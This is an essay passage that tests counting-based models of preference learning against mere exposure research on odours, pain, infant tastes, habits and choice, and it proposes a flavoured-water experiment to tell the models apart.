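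How much people like something may also depend less on how often they have seen it than on how often they have seen it relative to the alternatives. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when other characters in the series had appeared three times, but −0.02 when others had appeared 243 times. When they then varied relative and absolute exposure separately, relative exposure increased liking, while absolute exposure had no significant effect.

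This fits a normalised count, in which an outcome's preferred probability is its share of the total. If there were only one other character and both counts started at 1, a character seen nine times would have a share of 71 per cent if the other was seen three times, but 4 per cent if the other was seen 243 times. But Mrkva and Van Boven attribute the effect to salience. They think items that appear relatively often stand out and attract attention, which would make people like them more even without any preference counts.

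During a meal, the food a person is eating can lose more of its appeal than other foods do, so somebody who wants no more porridge may still want pudding. Psychologists call this sensory-specific satiety. If preferences were learned by counting observations, each spoonful would make porridge more appealing. A fixed preference over blood glucose does not explain the effect either, because it should make the pudding less attractive too. Lost novelty does not explain it, since the pudding may be just as familiar and the porridge is appealing again the next morning. The simplest fix is to make the preference depend on what the person has eaten recently.

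### Smells, pain and the tastes of newborns

Things people strongly dislike are the clearest test of whether frequent exposure is enough to create a preference. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar. Neutral and mildly pleasant ones also became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones became neither more nor less pleasant.

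A simple count cannot produce this pattern. Adding a fixed preference to the learned one for every odour does not produce it either, because the same number of exposures would then raise the preference for a foul smell by as many nats as for a neutral one. The results fit better if learning applies only to outcomes about which people have no strong fixed preference. Kim and colleagues divide the agent's preferences in a similar way. The results for very pleasant odours are weaker evidence, because their ratings may already have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much.

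However, the boundary between fixed and learned preferences doesn't simply follow whether something is good or bad. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, angry faces became 0.65 standard deviations more pleasant with exposure. People may quickly learn that a photograph of an angry face does no harm.

Frequent pain is harder to reconcile with the counting rule. If a man in constant pain made one observation per waking hour, he would record about 5,800 in a year. Under the rule, starting from counts of 1, he would then prefer pain to a sensation he had never had by 8.7 nats. People with chronic pain look for relief instead. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* notes that repeated electric shocks can lead either to adaptation or to sensitisation, in which the reaction becomes stronger. Neither amounts to wanting more shocks. A person who adapts could be registering each shock less strongly while still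 having the same preference against it.

Babies seem to accept sweet tastes more readily than bitter ones from birth, according to *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*. An agent with equal starting counts and no experience would prefer neither. A modeller could give sweetness a higher starting count, but that count would itself be an inherited preference.

However, experience begins before birth. Flavours from the mother's food reach the amniotic fluid and may make a baby more willing to eat those foods later. Zajonc's later review, *Mere Exposure*, reports exposure effects even before birth. Someone who thinks preferences depend only on how often something has been experienced could therefore argue that babies are born already used to sweetness. To test this, researchers could compare a bitter taste with a milder one that is just as new to the baby. An inherited aversion would make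 the baby reject the bitter taste more strongly, whereas past exposure alone would lead to the same response to both.

### Liking, choosing and habit

People can choose something more often without liking it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes an eight-month programme by Izumi and colleagues that put certain fruits and vegetables on American preschool menus twice a week. Children in the programme were more willing than children at another centre to try turnip, rutabaga and beet, three of the nine foods tested. Their odds of trying turnip were 3.5 times as high. But they did not like any of the vegetables significantly more. They may have learned that turnips are safe, which would change their beliefs but not their preferences.

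Exposure can affect what people choose as well as how they rate things. Zajonc describes an experiment in which women saw nonsense syllables up to ten times, then chose between boxes of stockings labelled with those syllables. They tended to pick the brand name they had seen more often. *Headlines win elections* used 40 presentations because the effect is usually reliable at about ten but can reverse for some stimuli at 30 or more. Participants in its mock election still tended to vote for the fictitious candidate whose name they had seen more often. These results are consistent with preferences based on a count of exposures, but also with a belief that well-known brands are reliable or that prominent politicians are competent.

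People can also pay more attention to things they like less. Zajonc cites work by Harrison in which one group rated how much they liked words, characters and faces, and another group explored them. The second group tended to explore the items that the first group liked less, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Of the four models, a count combined with epistemic value explains this best. A rarely seen item has a low learned preference but offers more information, so it can attract attention without being well liked.

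A habit is also different, because it attaches to an action and can persist whatever that action now leads to. The psychologist Abraham Maslow ran a series of studies in which students sat in the same chairs every time. Towards the end he asked whether anyone would like to change seats, and no one did. They may have grown fond of their chairs, but they may also have sat in them out of habit, or not wanted to be the only one to move.

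An experimenter can distinguish a habit from a preference by making access to the usual activity depend on doing something else. David Premack did this with monkeys that could operate a plunger, a hinged door and two levers. He recorded how often each monkey used each device, then locked a frequently used device until the monkey had operated one it used less. The monkeys generally used the less popular device more to unlock the other. A habit of pressing one lever would not explain why a monkey pulled a plunger to get access to it. But the experiment does not show that frequent use created the preference, because the monkeys had mostly chosen for themselves how often to use each device, and a fixed preference would explain the results equally well.

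### An experiment to separate the models

An experimenter could control frequency, safety, information and habit together with flavoured water. Participants would start with two mild flavours they liked equally and two bitter ones they disliked equally. They would taste each flavour four times, enough to recognise it and learn that it was harmless. Over the next few weeks, the experimenter would serve them one flavour from each pair five more times and the other 80 more times, with gaps between servings. The final test would come several days after the last serving, to let satiety wear off.

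In that test, participants would choose drinks by pressing new buttons marked with the names of the flavours. They would know that the study was ending, so they would have no reason to choose a drink for information. The models would then make different predictions:

| Model | Between the mild flavours | Between the bitter flavours | Frequent bitter against rare mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference | No difference | No difference | Mild |
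| Count | Frequent one | Frequent one | Bitter |
| Fixed and learned parts added for every flavour | Frequent one | Frequent one | Depends on which part is stronger |
| Fixed part for bitterness, learned part for the rest | Frequent one | No difference | Mild |

With starting counts of 1, the two flavours in each pair would end up with counts of 10 and 85, and a counting agent would choose the more frequent one 89 per cent of the time. With starting counts of 100, that would fall to 63 per cent. A small effect would therefore be compatible with the counting account, but a clear effect for the mild flavours and none for the bitter ones would refute it.

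To detect epistemic value, the experimenter could tell half the participants that they would take a paid test on identifying the flavours after making their choice. If they then chose the rarely served flavours more often than the other participants did, the difference would reflect the value of information. Switching the buttons would reveal a habit, because a participant who had one would keep pressing the same button and get a different drink. The experimenter should also ask participants to rate the flavours, because they might choose the frequent flavour more often without liking it any better, as the preschool children did with turnips.
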